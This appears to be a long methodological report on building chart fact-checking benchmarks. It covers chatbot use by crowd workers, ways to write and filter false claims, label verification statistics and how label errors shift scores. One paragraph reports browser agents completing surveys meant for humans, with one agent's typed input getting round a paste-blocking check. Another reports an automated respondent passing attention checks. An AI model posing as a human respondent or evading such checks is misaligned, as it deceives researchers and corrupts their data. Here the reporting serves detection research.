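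In the first well-known estimate, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33–46% used a language model. Summarising is close to the ideal task for a chatbot, so the figure does not transfer directly to claims about charts. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* and estimated that about a third of workers used one.

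Later figures for Prolific are lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers 928 Prolific participants from May to July 2025. Judging by their keystrokes, about 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite the researchers' steps to deter it. That summer, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected participants of using a model if they admitted it, copied survey text out and pasted outside text in, or pasted something for every open question. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each platform had only about 50 participants, so the 8% is four people, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. It is harder to say whether use on Prolific has really fallen since 2023, because the tasks and methods differ.

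These figures concern people who use chatbots, but software can now also complete a survey without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that an automated respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members' identities and behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sensible.

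Estimates of how many respondents are automated in the field differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, reports on 5,200 participants recruited through ten platforms. Agents were detected in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform, and those detected looked more like traditional scripts than language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another preprint, reports failure rates on AI-detection tests from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. Failing such a test doesn't prove that the respondent was an agent, so the higher rates may include careless people and people using a chatbot.

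Some of what looks like automation is fraud by people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker accounts. A bought account presumably keeps its approval rate and the qualifications its first owner earned by passing tests.

Gold items are a weak check on workers who submit a model's answers. GPT-4V scored 73.8% on one of the test sets, so a worker using it would get both gold items right about 54% of the time. With a model that matched the human score of 95.7%, the worker would get both right 92% of the time, and a running score would rank them among the best workers on the project. Gold items that people get right and models get wrong would catch some of these workers, but each new model would answer some of those items correctly and make them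 useless.

### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for a university laboratory, Prolific and Mechanical Turk both prohibited AI and automated tools. Researchers mostly have to enforce these rules themselves. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had crowdsourced free text. Of these, 44 had noticed text from language models in their data. Nearly all of the 44 had expected it, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks. After finding such text, 57% excluded it, 39% rejected submissions and 30% took no action.

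Asking workers not to use a model, and making it harder to do so, has the best experimental support. In a second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summarising task. They estimated that 27.6% of workers used a model when no measures were in place. A direct request not to use one reduced this to 24.0%, and combining the request with showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste reduced it to about 16%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had no clear effect. Among workers who apparently wrote their own summaries, those given the direct request kept fewer of the important keywords.

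A chart is already an image, so workers can't copy it into a chatbot as text, but this does little to stop them now that chatbots accept screenshots. Disabling paste seems of doubtful value too. When Xu and Malkin did it on Mechanical Turk, they still found at least 27.5% of respondents suspicious, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. For 13.7%, the page recorded no keystrokes, which suggests that they had switched off the blocking script. Disabling paste also removes a clue for detecting outsourced text, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. Xu and Malkin advise against it because the answers in their study got worse. They recommend recording paste events instead and telling participants so.

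Keystroke records give fairly direct evidence that someone did not type their answer, though not of where it came from. Checks based on them would need adjusting for chart claims. One of Xu and Malkin's rules flagged copied or pasted text only if it had at least ten words, and ChartCheck accepted claims of seven. Xu and Malkin also doubt that anyone would retype a chatbot's answer by hand, since this saves no time in a survey. It might save time with claims, because the average claim has 12.5 words, which take about 20 seconds to type, and most of the work is thinking of a false statement that sounds plausible.

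Some of the older signals do little to identify model use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written text, 64% counted unusually fast completion as a sign of it. The suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference could be chance. Asking workers afterwards identifies only some users. Of the 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues had strong grounds to suspect, 11 admitted using a model. Reading the answers helps, but in Xu and Malkin's study two researchers read them and passed 11 participants whom the copy-and-paste rules had flagged.

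Simply asking for human answers seems to deter some automated agents, at least when nobody has set them up to deceive. Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents on a survey in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version more than half the time, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed that version in seven of 30 attempts. Claude could also get round the block on pasting, because its typing did not trigger paste events.

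Prolific now sells researchers an "authenticity check" that looks for automated respondents. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that it was 100% accurate in the company's internal testing. In the comparison of ten platforms, which Prolific funded and Gordon led, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify this because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* similarly concludes that platforms' defences have not been independently tested against people trying to evade them.

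Most of these methods look for text that the worker did not write, so they cannot check a verifier who only clicks "supported" or "refuted". *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score such workers without knowing the right answers. Researchers first have a model label some of the items, then measure how far workers agree beyond what the model's answers explain. If two workers both copy the model, its answers explain all of their agreement, but workers who read the chart also agree on items that the model gets wrong. The method did well on existing crowdsourced datasets, though a chart project would first need to try it on workers known to copy or not to copy the model. Copied labels are a particular danger for a benchmark because where the model misreads a chart, its mistake becomes the official answer, and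 similar models later score points for repeating it.

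## Getting false claims written, and filtering what comes in

False claims are the hardest to write, even for workers who read charts well. For a true claim they only have to describe the chart, but for a false one they have to invent something believable. That may be why TabFact's verifiers rejected more of the refuted statements than of the supported ones.

The quickest way to write a false claim is to add "not" to a true one, so that "Hydro is the primary source" becomes "Hydro is not the primary source". One such claim is fine, and a verifier would rightly mark it as refuted. But if many workers do this, "not" will appear mostly in refuted claims, and a model can answer "refutes" whenever it sees the word, without looking at the chart. Researchers call a regularity like this an annotation artefact, and the word that signals the label a cue.

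### How FEVER's annotators made false claims

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. They gave annotators sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write claims, each about a single fact. The annotators then altered their claims in six ways. In the guidelines' example, the original claim is "Barack Obama toured the UK." Annotators could rephrase it, negate it ("Obama has never been to the UK before"), swap in something similar ("Barack Obama visited France") or dissimilar (he attended a dinner), make it more specific (he made a state visit to London) or make it more general (he visited a country in the EU).

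The annotators were native English speakers trained by the researchers or by experienced annotators, but in trials most still struggled to write negations that did more than add "not". Thorne and colleagues responded by giving them many examples of each kind of change. They also redesigned the screen to show all six kinds at once and highlight any altered claim containing "not".

Annotators could still submit the claim despite the highlighting, which also covered very little. The guidelines' example negation uses "never", which a highlight for "not" would miss and which can also reveal the label.

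Altering a claim doesn't always make it false. Swapping France and the UK in a claim about where Obama went may not make it false, because he could have visited both. Thorne and colleagues therefore had other annotators label the claims afterwards, without seeing the sentence each claim came from, and told them to be cautious. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but "Shakira is Canadian" should still be labelled "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships. Only about 20% of the claims in FEVER's training data were labelled refuted.

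False claims are easier to write about charts than about Wikipedia text. A pie chart gives each category exactly one share, so any clearly different number is false, and barring ties, only one bar in a bar chart can be the tallest. Replacing one item or value in a true claim with another therefore usually produces a claim that the chart clearly refutes, whereas the same kind of change often leaves a Wikipedia claim neither supported nor refuted.

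### Edits that make people read the chart

The bar chart in the earlier example of a writing test shows 80,000 museum visitors in 2019, 30,000 in 2020, 45,000 in 2021 and 70,000 in 2022. Five kinds of edit turn true claims about it into false ones.

| Edit | Supported claim | Refuted claim | What a checker has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a category | The museum had its fewest visitors in 2020 | The museum had its fewest visitors in 2021 | The 2021 bar and any lower one |
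| Change a number | About 45,000 people visited the museum in 2021 | About 60,000 people visited the museum in 2021 | One bar against the axis |
| Reverse a comparison | More people visited in 2019 than in 2022 | Fewer people visited in 2019 than in 2022 | Two bars |
| Reverse a trend | Visitor numbers rose every year from 2020 to 2022 | Visitor numbers fell every year from 2020 to 2022 | The direction of change across three bars |
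| Exaggerate | Visitor numbers more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 | Visitor numbers more than tripled between 2020 and 2022 | Two bars, and the ratio between them |

The true and false versions do not always need the same amount of reading. A checker has to look at all four bars to confirm that 2020 had the fewest visitors, but can refute the claim that 2021 did just by noticing that the 2020 bar is lower.

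When workers change a number to make a claim false, the result is most useful if the new value is far enough from the true one for a reader to see the difference on the chart, but close enough to be plausible to someone who hasn't seen it. Akhtar and colleagues labelled the features of 100 ChartCheck charts and found that only 47.5% printed values next to the data points. On the others, a reader has to estimate from the axis and could not tell a true figure of 45,000 visitors from a false one of 47,000. A claim of 450,000 would be easy to refute, but many people would doubt it without seeing the chart.

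The trend claim is the weakest of the five. Most people know that museums closed in 2020 and recovered afterwards, so they would guess that "fell every year from 2020 to 2022" is false. The same edit would work better on a chart about something obscure, such as a small country's timber exports.

Reversals can also create cues. If workers usually start from a rise and reverse it, "fell" becomes a sign of a refuted claim, just as "not" did. The instructions should ask for some supported claims about falls, such as "Visitor numbers fell between 2019 and 2020". Assigning a kind of edit at random for each chart would also help keep workers from relying on their favourite. They would need permission to skip edits that don't fit, as FEVER's annotators had. For example, a pie chart for a single year has no trend to reverse.

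### What ChartCheck's filters catch and miss

Akhtar and colleagues told workers not to write simple claims, showed them examples, and then checked each submission automatically. Their description of the checks differs between the main text and the appendix of the published paper. The main text gives a claim length of 7 to 30 words, while the appendix gives 5 to 30 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Counting punctuation doesn't explain the appendix's lower minimum, because a seven-word sentence with a full stop has eight tokens. The examples of hedging words also differ. The appendix lists "mostly, perhaps, and some", as did the first version of the paper, so the appendix may describe an earlier set of rules.

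The length limits on claims catch fragments such as "Gas is low" and pasted paragraphs, but not empty sentences of the right length, such as "The chart shows that the museum had a lot of visitors". They also reject some good short claims, such as "Attendance peaked in 2022", which is false, definite and easy to get wrong but has only four words. A worker who hits the minimum will probably add "according to the chart" without improving the claim. Su and colleagues set the minimum for ClimateViz at ten words, which would have been very strict for ChartCheck, whose claims are much shorter on average.

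Explanations had to be 10 to 100 words long. The minimum excludes "because it is true", but not "The claim is false because the chart shows it is wrong", which has eleven words and explains nothing. It may also have encouraged padding. The explanation for the Romanian gas claim describes gas as supplying ten percent of the country's electricity "as a source of power". Without those last five words, the explanation would have nine words, one below the minimum.

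The duplicate check catches workers who paste the same sentence for several charts or for both labels. If it only looks for exact matches, it misses rewordings such as "Gas supplied 10% of the electricity" and "10% of the electricity came from gas". Loosening it to catch similar sentences would be a mistake, because the best false claims differ from their true partners by a single word or number. The check also covers explanations, where repetition can be reasonable. "The museum had 30,000 visitors in 2020 and 70,000 in 2022" explains both why "more than doubled" is right and why "more than tripled" is wrong, but the worker would have to reword it for one of them.

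The filter for hedging words is meant to remove claims that a chart can't settle. No chart can refute "Perhaps gas supplied half of the electricity", because the speaker has not committed to anything. "Mostly" is also reasonable to ban, since some readers take it to mean more than half and others the largest share. Banning "some" makes less sense, because "Some years had more than 90,000 visitors" is a definite claim that the museum chart refutes.

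Word lists also miss most kinds of vagueness. The FEVER guidelines banned cautious language such as "might be", but annotators still flagged 6.63% of the claims as too vague or ambiguous. One was "Sons of Anarchy premiered.", which has no hedging word. The annotators later listed words that caused trouble, including "many", "several", "rarely", "popular" and "famous". Akhtar and colleagues include none of these in their examples.

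This filter makes the benchmark less realistic. Someone can mislead people with a chart without asserting anything, and "maybe the lockdown did nothing" may work better than a flat statement because it is harder to disprove. Claims like that are probably common in real misinformation, but a benchmark with this filter has none of them. Projects that start from real claims face a similar problem. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collected claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, then used language models to rewrite them into about 72,000 short, self-contained statements because the raw wording was often incomplete or gave away the verdict. A model that does well on either dataset has still had little practice with claims as people phrase them.

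The main text and the appendix describe the last filter differently. According to the main text, a refuted claim could not be a simple negation of the supported one. A program can test this by removing "not" from the refuted claim and comparing the rest with the supported claim. It would need to treat "did rise" and "rose" as the same, and it would still miss "Visitor numbers failed to rise". According to the appendix, the check looked for negation words in refuted claims and explanations, which is simpler to program but also affects good claims.

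### Five claims run through the filters

As short rules, the claim filters look roughly like this. The hedging words combine the examples from the main text and the appendix. The negation words are a guess, because Akhtar and colleagues don't list theirs.

1. Reject a claim with fewer than 7 or more than 30 words.
2. Reject a claim that matches an earlier one, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
3. Reject a claim containing "perhaps", "maybe", "occasionally", "mostly" or "some".
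4. Reject a refuted claim if removing the negation leaves the supported claim.
5. Reject a refuted claim containing "not", "no" or "never".

Suppose a worker has written "Visitor numbers rose every year after 2020" as the supported claim for the museum chart. The table shows what happens to five possible refuted claims.

| Refuted claim | Result | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor numbers did not rise every year after 2020 | Rejected by rules 4 and 5 | Yes |
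| The museum had its fewest visitors in 2021 | Accepted | Yes |
| No year had fewer than 40,000 visitors | Rejected by rule 5 | No, it is a good claim |
| Some years had more than 90,000 visitors | Rejected by rule 3 | No, it is a good claim |
| The museum was quite popular with tourists in 2020 | Accepted | No, the chart cannot settle it |

The rules reject two of the three good claims. "No year had fewer than 40,000 visitors" is arguably the best of the five, because a checker has to look along the bars for an exception. Without rule 5, that claim would be accepted but no bad claim in the table would be, since rule 4 already catches the first one.

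Five invented claims can't show how often these mistakes happen in practice, but they do suggest enforcing some rules more strictly than others. A hard block on length and exact duplicates puts little burden on workers, who can easily fix the problem. For hedging and negation, it is safer to highlight the word, as FEVER does. The highlight warns the worker, who can rewrite the claim or keep it, and a researcher can read the claims that workers kept.

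### A filter on only one label

Rule 5 rejects good claims, but a worse problem is that it applies only to refuted claims. A worker can still write "Hydro did not supply half of Romania's electricity" as a supported claim, since hydro's share is 36%. If the filter removes every refuted claim with a negation word, all the remaining claims with one are supported. A model trained on this data can then learn that "not" means "supports", the opposite of the cue the filter removed.

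Workers may strengthen the new cue without meaning to. If the form rejects "not" in the false claim, a worker can start with a false claim such as "Gas supplied half of the electricity" and negate it to get the true one, "Gas did not supply half of the electricity". This takes as little effort as the original trick. Rule 4 wouldn't catch it, because that rule looks only for refuted claims that negate the supported one, so a program should check each pair for negation in both directions.

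Akhtar and colleagues don't report whether supported claims could contain negation words, or whether a negation word led to outright rejection. How strongly negation signals a false claim also depends on how often workers negate true claims, which someone would have to count in the finished data.

Applying the rule to both labels would avoid the imbalance, but then the benchmark could not test whether models understand negation. It would be better to allow "not" under both labels and ask for some negated claims of each kind, for example one supported and one refuted in each taskset. A ban on negation makes little sense for explanations of refuted claims, because the natural way to explain why the gas claim is wrong is "Gas supplied 10%, not 50%".

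### Who writes the false claims

In ChartCheck, the same worker wrote a supported and a refuted claim for each chart. If that worker often begins with "According to the chart", the phrase should appear under both labels and so not help predict the label. Because false claims are hard to write, several projects have given them to a different writer, which removes this protection.

SciFact is a dataset of 1,409 claims about biomedical research. For *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had 23 experts and students write claims based on sentences that cite other articles. Such sentences usually report the cited article correctly, so hardly any of the claims were false. One expert in language processing then wrote false versions, avoiding words like "not" and skipping any claim that couldn't be made false without one. Most of the edits reversed the direction of an effect, so that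 a blood count that "protects against severe anemia" became one that "raises vulnerability to severe anemia". A model that saw only the claims got 44.5% of the three-way labels right, barely more than the 41.3% it would get by always answering "supports".

That is a good result, though the training set had only 809 claims, which gave the model little chance to learn subtle habits. The method is also hard to scale. SciFact has 337 refuted claims and ChartCheck has 5,125. At three minutes each, one expert would need more than 250 hours to write ChartCheck's, all in that person's style. If the expert always skips a certain kind of claim, that kind can appear as supported but never as refuted.

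Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) also edited claims by hand for *MuSciClaims*. They automatically extracted supported claims from scientific articles, then manually altered them to contradict the figures. The models they tested tended to judge claims as supported, which suggests that the edits were not obvious to the models. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimEval*, avoided having to write false claims by changing the figure or table and leaving the claim as it was.

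For ClimateViz, Su and colleagues kept the supported claims that volunteers had written and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn them into refuted ones. GPT-4o reversed trends, exaggerated, or swapped one measurement for another, producing 23,190 candidates. They then compared each candidate with its original using an inference model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the 20,148 candidates that the model scored above 0.8 for contradiction. Two domain experts read these for grammar and checked them against the charts, and 19,504 remain in the dataset.

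The inference model checked only whether two sentences conflict. This works when the original claim is true and the conflict is real, but the filter probably favours blunt contradictions, such as "upward" against "downward", over small numerical changes. It can also make mistakes. One published example changes the subject of "Average sunshine duration in August 2021 for England was approximately 186.6 hours" to average maximum temperature. Temperature isn't measured in hours, so anyone can reject that claim without a chart. In another, a "slight" upward shift becomes a "significant" one. If this happens often, "significant" becomes a cue that a claim is false. Readers may also disagree about what counts as significant.

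GPT-4o also helped to write the claims labelled "not enough information", so only the supported claims in ClimateViz come purely from people. Any distinctive GPT-4o wording is therefore evidence against the "supports" label. Su and colleagues tested models in two input settings, both of which include the chart, so their scores don't show how well a model could do from the claim alone.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) is the closest test of model-written claims. It used an older dataset for which crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences about the scene, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They then trained a classifier to guess the label from the sentence alone, without the caption. It was right 72%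 of the time on the human sentences and 86% to 96% on the models' sentences.

The models often made sentences false in the same few ways. For a caption about two women hiking, GPT-4 wrote that two women were swimming in a pool, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times among its 133,629 training sentences. But when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones. A project that checked only whether the labels were right would therefore have preferred GPT-4's data, despite the repetition.

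This result may overstate the risk for ClimateViz. GPT-4 invented whole sentences from a caption, whereas GPT-4o started from a volunteer's claim and, in the published examples, changed only a word or two, which leaves less room for the model's habits to show. However, GPT-4 wrote the sentences for all three labels, so its style alone did not reveal the label. GPT-4o did not rewrite the supported claims in ClimateViz, so traces of its style could mark a claim as not supported. One precaution would be to have it rephrase the supported claims too, without changing their meaning. FEVER's annotators did something similar by hand, since rephrasing was one of their six alterations.

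Rothermel and colleagues were instead short of true claims, because fact-checkers mostly review false ones and only about 0.3% of the reviews yielded a claim that was acceptable as it stood. They used GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write about 32,000 corrected versions of false claims. To keep the style from revealing the label, they had models judge whether people would want to share each corrected claim, as they had shared the originals, and this removed 23.1%. Some of the remaining claims may still be wordy or unnatural. The models they tested did no better on the corrected claims, and without web search they all made larger errors on true claims than on false ones. But these were general-purpose models not trained on the dataset, and Rothermel and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on it might still learn to recognise the rewritten claims.

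## Confirming the labels

After automatic filtering, a claim's label still rests only on its writer's judgement, so Akhtar and colleagues had three other workers check each claim against its chart. These workers saw the intended label and could accept it without checking carefully, whereas FEVER's second annotators had to choose the label themselves. Hiding the label adds no expense and lets a project count the writer's label as a fourth, independent vote.

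### Voting or rewriting

Suppose a worker submits "Visitor numbers rose every year after 2019" as a supported claim for the museum chart. The label is wrong, because visits fell from 80,000 to 30,000 in 2020. A verifier can change the label to refuted, or keep the label and change 2019 to 2020.

If two of the three verifiers change the label, the new label has a majority. Rewritten claims are harder to combine, because three verifiers may produce three different sentences. As *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out, majority voting needs a set of answers small enough for some workers to give the same one. Somebody has to pick one of the sentences, and only the verifier who wrote it has checked it against the chart, so it needs the same three-person check as the original claim.

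The first version of the ChartCheck paper describes workers correcting the claim, but the published wording could mean that they corrected either the claim or the label. The surplus of supported claims in the finished dataset suggests that some labels changed, though dropped claims could also explain it. Akhtar and colleagues do not report how many claims the verifiers corrected, or how they merged three sets of corrections.

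Rewriting a ChartCheck claim can also leave its explanation inconsistent with the new wording. A similar mismatch occurred in *ChartGalaxy++* (2026), a dataset of annotated charts, where reviewers corrected a year from 1997 to 1999 in the description of one chart element, but the summary of that element's group still gave 1997.

It is simpler to vote first, then relabel or drop the claims that fail, and rewrite only the ones worth saving. If verifiers rewrote 10% of ChartCheck's 10,480 claims, having three new workers check each rewritten claim would take about 3,100 judgments, a tenth of the first round.

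### Agreement beyond chance

Two workers who toss coins between two labels agree half the time, so a raw agreement rate flatters them. Randolph's kappa corrects for this by assuming that a guesser picks each answer equally often. With k possible answers, and P for the share of pairs of workers who agree, it is

kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 0 means agreement is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. Akhtar and colleagues multiply the score by 100 and report 66.2 for filtering charts, 61.5 for verifying claims and 51.4 for verifying explanations. On the 1977 Landis and Koch scale they use, agreement above 61 is "substantial", and the score for verifying claims is only just above that. The score for explanations is "moderate", perhaps because an explanation can be partly right.

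Fleiss's kappa, the more common measure, uses the answers workers actually gave to estimate how often they would agree by chance. Suppose verifiers said "the label fits" 85% of the time. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on 74.5% of claims (0.85² + 0.15²), so an observed agreement of 81% would give a Fleiss's kappa of only about 0.25, compared with a Randolph's kappa of 0.62. In the first version of their paper, Akhtar and colleagues say they chose Randolph's kappa because Fleiss's can be low on unbalanced data even when agreement is high.

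Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) sets out both positions. Gwet objects that Fleiss's formula treats every answer as if it were a guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items being judged are nearly all alike. Their point applies to verification, where the job is to find the few bad labels. If all three workers accepted every claim without looking, Randolph's kappa would be 1, its maximum.

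The choice of measure hardly matters if ChartCheck's verifiers in effect chose between "supports" and "refutes", because the labels are split 51 to 49 and both formulas give about 0.61. It does matter if they instead judged whether the intended label fitted. Publishing the raw votes would settle this.

### What a kappa of 61.5 implies

With two labels, a kappa of 0.615 means that pairs of workers agreed on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.615, or about 81%, of their judgments. When three workers choose between two labels, they either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. An agreement rate of 81% therefore implies that the workers split on about 29% of claims.

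Estimating the workers' accuracy also requires assuming that their errors are independent and that every worker is equally likely to be right on every claim. If each is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81, which gives p ≈ 0.89. A majority of three is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 97%. Both figures are inferred from one published number, and the 97% applies to the labels only if the majority decided them.

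The second assumption fails for charts that mislead most readers. If a tenth of the claims concern such charts, for example ones with two vertical axes, and each worker judges only 30% of those claims correctly, workers must judge 91% of the other claims correctly to keep overall agreement at 81%. The majority is then right on 98% of the ordinary claims but only 22% of those about misleading charts, or 90% overall. The same kappa can therefore occur when 3% of the labels are wrong or when 10% are.

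If the workers are equally good, any variation in item difficulty lowers the majority's accuracy for a given level of agreement, so 97% is the best case. Differences in skill between workers can raise that accuracy, since two excellent workers will outvote a poor third. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates error due to the item, the annotator and the circumstances of the work, whereas a single kappa score combines them.

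### Giving better workers more weight

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each worker's reliability without gold items. It takes the majority vote as a provisional label for each claim, then estimates how often each worker answers correctly on supported claims and, separately, on refuted ones. It recalculates the labels, using those rates to weight the votes, and repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing. Having two rates per worker helps with people who favour one answer. Someone who calls every claim supported is always right on supported claims and always wrong on refuted ones, so their votes get no weight.

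If a worker's accuracy p is the same for both labels, the best weight for their vote is log(p/(1 − p)). Workers who are right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time get weights of 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, so the first should overrule the other two. For workers at 90%, 85% and 80%, the weights are 2.20, 1.73 and 1.39, so any two outvote the third, as in a plain majority. With three votes per claim, weighting therefore changes a label only when one worker is much more accurate than the other two, or when a worker is right half the time or less, which makes their weight zero or negative.

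*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out when a plain majority vote is the best rule. If all workers have the same error rate on both labels, it is best as long as each label's share of the claims is larger than that error rate. ChartCheck's labels are almost balanced and the inferred error rate is 11%, so under those assumptions weighting the votes would gain nothing. But if workers judged whether the intended label fitted, and more than 89% of the intended labels were right to begin with, a two-to-one vote against a label would be wrong more often than right. It would then be better to change labels only on a unanimous vote.

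Weighting votes helps more when workers differ a lot. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators: five good, five mediocre and two worse than chance. With three, five or seven votes per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. Without the two worst annotators, the gain fell to 3.0–3.5 points. A simpler weighting rule gave the same labels as majority voting at three votes. In another simulation, *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority voting got worse when some annotators were systematically strict and others lenient, while Dawid–Skene stayed accurate.

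Real annotators may not behave as a simulation assumes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case in which Dawid–Skene does worse than majority voting because some workers are experts on only one type of item and the method also trusts them on the other type. The model can represent a worker who is excellent at refuting claims but poor at confirming them, but not one who reads pie charts well and line charts badly.

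Newer models also account for the difficulty of the item. In the simplest of them, the chance of a right answer depends on the worker's ability minus the item's difficulty. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested such models on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The models were more consistent than most alternatives but not the best on every dataset. Methods of this kind cannot correct the label when all three workers misread a claim in the same way, because they use only the votes.

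For a project like ChartCheck, Dawid–Skene is worth running because the data already exist. With 50 verifiers, each would have made about 630 judgments, which is plenty to estimate two rates per verifier. It makes sense to compare the Dawid–Skene labels with the majority's and have a person review the claims where they differ.

### The students' review

Akhtar and colleagues do not report how many labels the postgraduates changed while reviewing ChartCheck's test claims. That number would be the best available estimate of the crowd's error rate.

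The students also rewrote simple claims, which raises the same problem as rewriting by the crowd. Checking "The museum had 30,000 visitors in 2020" means reading one bar. Checking "The museum had fewer visitors in 2020 and 2021 combined than in 2019" means reading three bars and adding two of the values, and the claim is true by only 5,000 visitors. A student who misread the 2021 bar as 55,000 would give it the wrong label. The paper describes no later check on the new wording.

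The rewriting seems to have been limited. Of the 230 test claims that Akhtar and colleagues sorted by kind of reasoning, around 130 were still simple, requiring only one kind.

Su and colleagues report a Randolph's kappa of 76.5 for the two domain experts who checked ClimateViz's claims. If the experts had only two options, keeping or discarding a claim, this means they agreed about 88% of the time.

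### How wrong labels change scores

A model that judges every claim correctly still loses a point for each wrong label. If e is the share of wrong labels and a is the share of claims a model judges correctly, the model scores a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, provided its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. The second term counts the claims that both the model and the label get wrong, where the two agree because there are only two possible labels.

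| Model's true accuracy | Score with 3% wrong labels | Score with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% |
| 75% | 74% | 70% |

People scored 95.7% on ChartCheck. If their mistakes were unrelated to those in the test labels, at most 4.3% of the labels could be wrong, which rules out the pessimistic 10%. If 3% were wrong, people would have judged almost 99% of claims correctly. But anyone who misread a chart in the same way as the verifiers and students would be marked correct, so the human score cannot rule out shared mistakes.

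Label errors unrelated to the models' predictions narrow the gaps between scores but don't change the ranking on average. The ranking can change when one model matches the wrong labels more often than another. ChartCheck's best fine-tuned system beat GPT-4V by only about 16 of the 1,920 test claims. If 3% of the labels (58 claims) were wrong, correcting them would put GPT-4V ahead if the fine-tuned system had matched just nine more of the wrong labels than GPT-4V. This is plausible because the fine-tuned system learned from labels made by the same crowd.

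Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reordering in text fact-checking. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including SciFact. When a model disagreed with the label and three automated judges approved its reasoning, people inspected the example. Of the 344 examples they inspected, 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, from second of nine to fifth.

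All nine scores rose, by 8 to 13 points. Some of that rise comes from the method, which looked for bad examples only where a language model's answer differed from the label, and so kept any wrong label that the models also gave. About a tenth of the ambiguous cases depended on rounding, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3". Charts without printed values probably produce more rounding cases.

### Finding the wrong labels

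Checking the claims that models are marked wrong on is an efficient way to find bad labels if the models are accurate. If 3% of labels are wrong, a model that judges 75% of claims correctly will be marked wrong on 26.5% of them, and only about one in twelve of those claims will have a bad label. For a model that judges 99% of claims correctly, about three in four will.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, rechecked 618 claims that competing systems had got wrong, favouring those that the most systems missed. Only three had been wrongly labelled supported or refuted. Another 87 had been labelled "not enough information" although Wikipedia contained relevant evidence, an error that is less likely when the evidence is a single chart. Most system failures were not evidence of a wrong label, because the best system labelled only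 68% of claims correctly and a system could also fail a claim by citing incomplete evidence.

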